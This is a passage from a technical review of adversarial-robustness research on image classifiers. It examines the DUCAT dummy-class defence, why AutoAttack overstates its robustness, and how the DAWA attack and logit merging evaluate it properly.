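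Purification still makes an ordinary classifier harder to fool in a single attempt, and CRDR keeps some accuracy at 4/255 under a long attack with a working gradient. However, when Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven leading RobustBench models, it lowered the accuracy of every one. *TARO* proposes a newer diffusion purifier that withstood the smooth attack much better than DiffPure, but only in its designers' own tests.

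## Dummy-class defences and an attack with the wrong goal

Early attacks on purification defences did badly because their gradients were poor. An attack with accurate gradients can also fail if it aims for outputs that aren't errors by the defended model. Dummy-class defences cause this problem by giving a classifier extra outputs, which ordinary attacks wrongly treat as errors.

### Two outputs for every class

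Adversarial training teaches a model to give an image and its attacked version the same label, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that this requirement is too strict. They compared four kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that up to 40% of adversarial examples fooled the models whichever method they used.

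Their defence, DUCAT, gives a model for K classes 2K outputs. Each real class has a dummy class as its partner. During training, an unaltered photograph of a cat has a label with a weight of 0.75 on "cat" and 0.25 on "dummy cat". An attacked photograph of a cat has its whole weight on "dummy cat". To classify an image, the model finds its highest output, g, and maps any dummy class back to its partner:

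prediction = g if g ≤ K, and g − K if g > K

Wang and colleagues add DUCAT near the end of ordinary adversarial training, at epoch 105 of 130 on CIFAR-10. DUCAT lengthens each epoch by about 13% on average.

The idea appeared in at least two earlier papers. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) also doubled the outputs and labelled each attacked image with its true class index plus the number of classes. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) predict the class whose pair contains the largest output, which gives the same answer as DUCAT's mapping. They report 95.01% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and say they are not trying to match the most robust models.

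Wang and colleagues made more ambitious claims for DUCAT. They reported that, on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD, it raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 82.92% to 88.81%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 46.74% to 58.61%. The highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack among the 18 rival methods they list is 53.65%.

### Winning against the wrong output

Suppose a model has three real classes and gives an image these logits, and class 1 is correct.

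| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dummy output | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary attack is designed to push the real output for class 1 below the highest other output. Here the real output is 2 and the highest other output is 5, so the usual margin is 2 − 5 = −3 and the attack appears to have succeeded. But the 5 belongs to the dummy for class 1, which the model maps back to class 1, the correct answer. Lowering the real output from 2 to −10 would make the attack look more successful without changing the prediction.

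To fool this model, some output outside the correct pair must be higher than both outputs in it. A proper attack therefore has to make this margin negative:

max( z_y, z_{y+K} ) − max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of z_i

In the example, the margin is 5 − 1 = 4. Lowering only the dummy output to 0.5 still leaves a margin of 2 − 1 = 1, so the attacker must push both outputs below 1 or raise a rival output above them.

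### How AutoAttack met the extra outputs

Wang and colleagues report running AutoAttack with its default settings. Under their threat model, the attacker can see all 2K outputs but doesn't know the mapping, which they treat as a separate step outside the network. This implies that AutoAttack targeted the 20 raw outputs of the CIFAR-10 model, and that they applied the mapping only when scoring the resulting images. They almost certainly scored the mapped predictions, because DUCAT trains the model to put attacked images in the paired dummy class, and counting each of those as an error would have given a figure far below 58.61%.

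If so, the figure is still a valid upper bound, because the defence does classify those images correctly. But AutoAttack would have stopped too soon. Once Auto-PGD had moved an image into the paired dummy class, AutoAttack would not have run the other attacks on it, even though Auto-PGD had stopped before fooling the defence.

AutoAttack did break a simpler version, in which Wang and colleagues put the whole weight for unaltered images on the real class. That model did very well under ten steps of PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that it had overfitted to the training attack and that the shared 0.75/0.25 label prevents this. Starting DUCAT too early, at epoch 100, also led to a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. Their comparisons of settings included AutoAttack results, so the choice of the final version may have favoured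 models on which AutoAttack happens to do badly.

### The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack

A 2026 preprint introduced the Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA), which attacks both outputs of the correct pair. Its loss has two parts:

L = α · CE(z/g, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/g, y + K)

α = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · (z_y − z_{y+K}) ) )

CE is the cross-entropy for the given class. Raising the first part makes the real class less likely, and raising the second makes its dummy class less likely. The weight α favours the part whose class has the higher output, and the constant c sets how sharply it does so. The attack divides the logits by g, the gap between the two highest, to keep the gradient from vanishing. It treats α and g as constants when it computes the gradient.

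With the logits in the example and c = 2, α is about 0.002, so nearly all the weight is on the dummy output. If the attack makes the two outputs equal, each part gets half the weight.

The basic version takes 100 steps. A multi-target version takes 1,000 and tries to raise both outputs of a chosen wrong class instead. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three models that use DUCAT. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the same training without DUCAT. MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training.

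| Training | AutoAttack | DAWA | DAWA, multi-target | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% | 47.72% |

Under DAWA, all three models are less robust than their counterparts without DUCAT. The figures in the last column are also upper bounds, but AutoAttack is usually accurate to a fraction of a percentage point on ordinary adversarially trained models. DUCAT therefore seems to have gained accuracy on unaltered images by losing robustness, which is the trade-off it was meant to ease. On CIFAR-100, the multi-target version reduced the three models' robust accuracy from 25–28% to 10–18%.

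The preprint's AutoAttack figures match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place on all six models, even though Wang and colleagues averaged theirs over three training runs. The preprint therefore probably reuses their figures instead of reporting a new AutoAttack run. Differences between training runs could shift the comparison a little, but are unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points.

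A better control is MIFPE, an older attack that rescales the logits in the same way but targets only the true class. With the same number of steps, step-size schedule and momentum as DAWA, it left the PGD-trained model with 65.14% accuracy, while DAWA left it with 32.01%. Most of that difference must come from DAWA's second goal. An attack with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss was weaker still, leaving 73.03% accuracy. That loss raises the highest output other than the true class's, which in this defence is often the paired dummy's.

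Only this preprint reports DAWA's result, and no independent re-test or reply from DUCAT's designers is known. The printed algorithm clips each attacked image to the budget around the original and stops only when the proper margin is negative, so its successes should be valid if the code does the same. Wang and colleagues have published their code, which makes the claim easy to check. The preprint doesn't cover DUCAT with TRADES or the larger WideResNet models. For those larger models, Wang and colleagues report accuracy under AutoAttack of up to 59.44% with the ordinary training images and 62.74% with added synthetic ones.

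### Merging the pairs before the attack

An evaluator could have corrected AutoAttack's goal without inventing a new loss. The simplest way is to replace each pair of outputs with the larger one before the attack sees them:

m_k = max( z_k, z_{k+K} )

Merging turns the six logits in the example into 5, 1 and 0. The predictions stay the same, and an attack that changes which merged output is highest has fooled the defence.

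Square Attack would then minimise m_y minus the highest other m_k, which is the margin given above. In the example, its loss on the raw outputs is −3, so it would stop. On the merged outputs the loss is 4, and it would keep only changes that narrow the gap between the higher output of the correct pair and the highest output of any other pair. Square Attack needs no gradient, so taking the maximum causes no difficulty. But it is usually several points weaker than the full ensemble on adversarially trained models, so it might not match DAWA by itself.

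Merging would also help the targeted attacks, because their nine targets would then cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Without merging, the model has 19 outputs other than the true class, including that class's dummy.

Taking the maximum has a drawback for the gradient attacks, because the gradient follows only the larger output of the pair. Suppose an attack lowers the dummy output from 5 to 1.9, just below the real output of 2. The next step works only on the real output and may push the dummy output back up. DAWA's smooth weight avoids much of this problem. In tests on the PGD-trained model, DAWA worked best with c near 2 and less well with c at 100, where α puts almost all the weight on the larger output.

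Adding the probabilities of each pair gives a smoother merger. The cross-entropy for the correct pair becomes −log(p_y + p_{y+K}), and its gradient with respect to the logits is

- p_y − w for the real output,
- p_{y+K} − (1 − w) for its dummy, and
- p_i for every other output,

where w = p_y / (p_y + p_{y+K}). This w equals DAWA's α when c is 1, so without the rescaling by g, the two losses have the same gradient. Auto-PGD on outputs merged in this way would therefore pursue nearly the same goal as DAWA.

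Adding the probabilities in each pair can occasionally give a different prediction from the defence's. If one pair has logits of 1 and 1 and another has 1.5 and −5, the first pair has the larger total probability, but the second contains the highest single output. An evaluator would need to check the final images with the defence's own rule.

Merging probably would have fixed most of the test, but DAWA's evaluation doesn't include an AutoAttack run on merged outputs, so we don't know how close the result would come to 29.52%. If the evaluator merged the outputs into a bare class number, the gradient attacks would still fail, but now because the output would be flat almost everywhere.

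### The designers' own adaptive tests

Wang and colleagues did consider an attacker who tries to avoid the paired dummy class. They ran ten steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen target, either a real class or a dummy one. The table shows the accuracy of the PGD-trained models under this attack.

| Model | Untargeted PGD | Random real target | Random dummy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DUCAT | 51.81% | 73.02% | Not applicable |
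| With DUCAT | 65.10% | 70.23% | 70.77% |

They concluded that targeted attacks are less dangerous to DUCAT than untargeted ones. However, they tried only one target class per image, while an attacker can try all nine wrong classes and needs only one to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues had used that approach against a defence with a separate detector for each class.

Comparing the rows is more informative. The model with DUCAT leads by 13 points under untargeted PGD, but falls almost three points behind when the attack has to target a class other than the paired dummy class. Consistency training shows the same reversal, from a lead of nearly 14 points to a deficit of about two. One would expect this if much of the lead came from attacks ending in the dummy class.

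Levi and Kontorovich had already warned that untargeted PGD can steer an image into the adversarial class paired with its true class. They generate their training examples with random targets that exclude both outputs of the correct pair.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a white-box attacker knows the network's structure, weights and gradients, but not the mapping that runs after it. A defender could pair the real and dummy classes in any order, and an attacker would have to work out the pairs from queries. But DUCAT puts a quarter of the label for each unaltered image on its dummy class. An attacker who has the network could run a few ordinary images from each class and see which dummy output tends to be highest, without querying the deployed service. A figure that depends on keeping the pairs secret also isn't comparable with the white-box figures of the 18 rival methods, which don't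 rely on such a secret.
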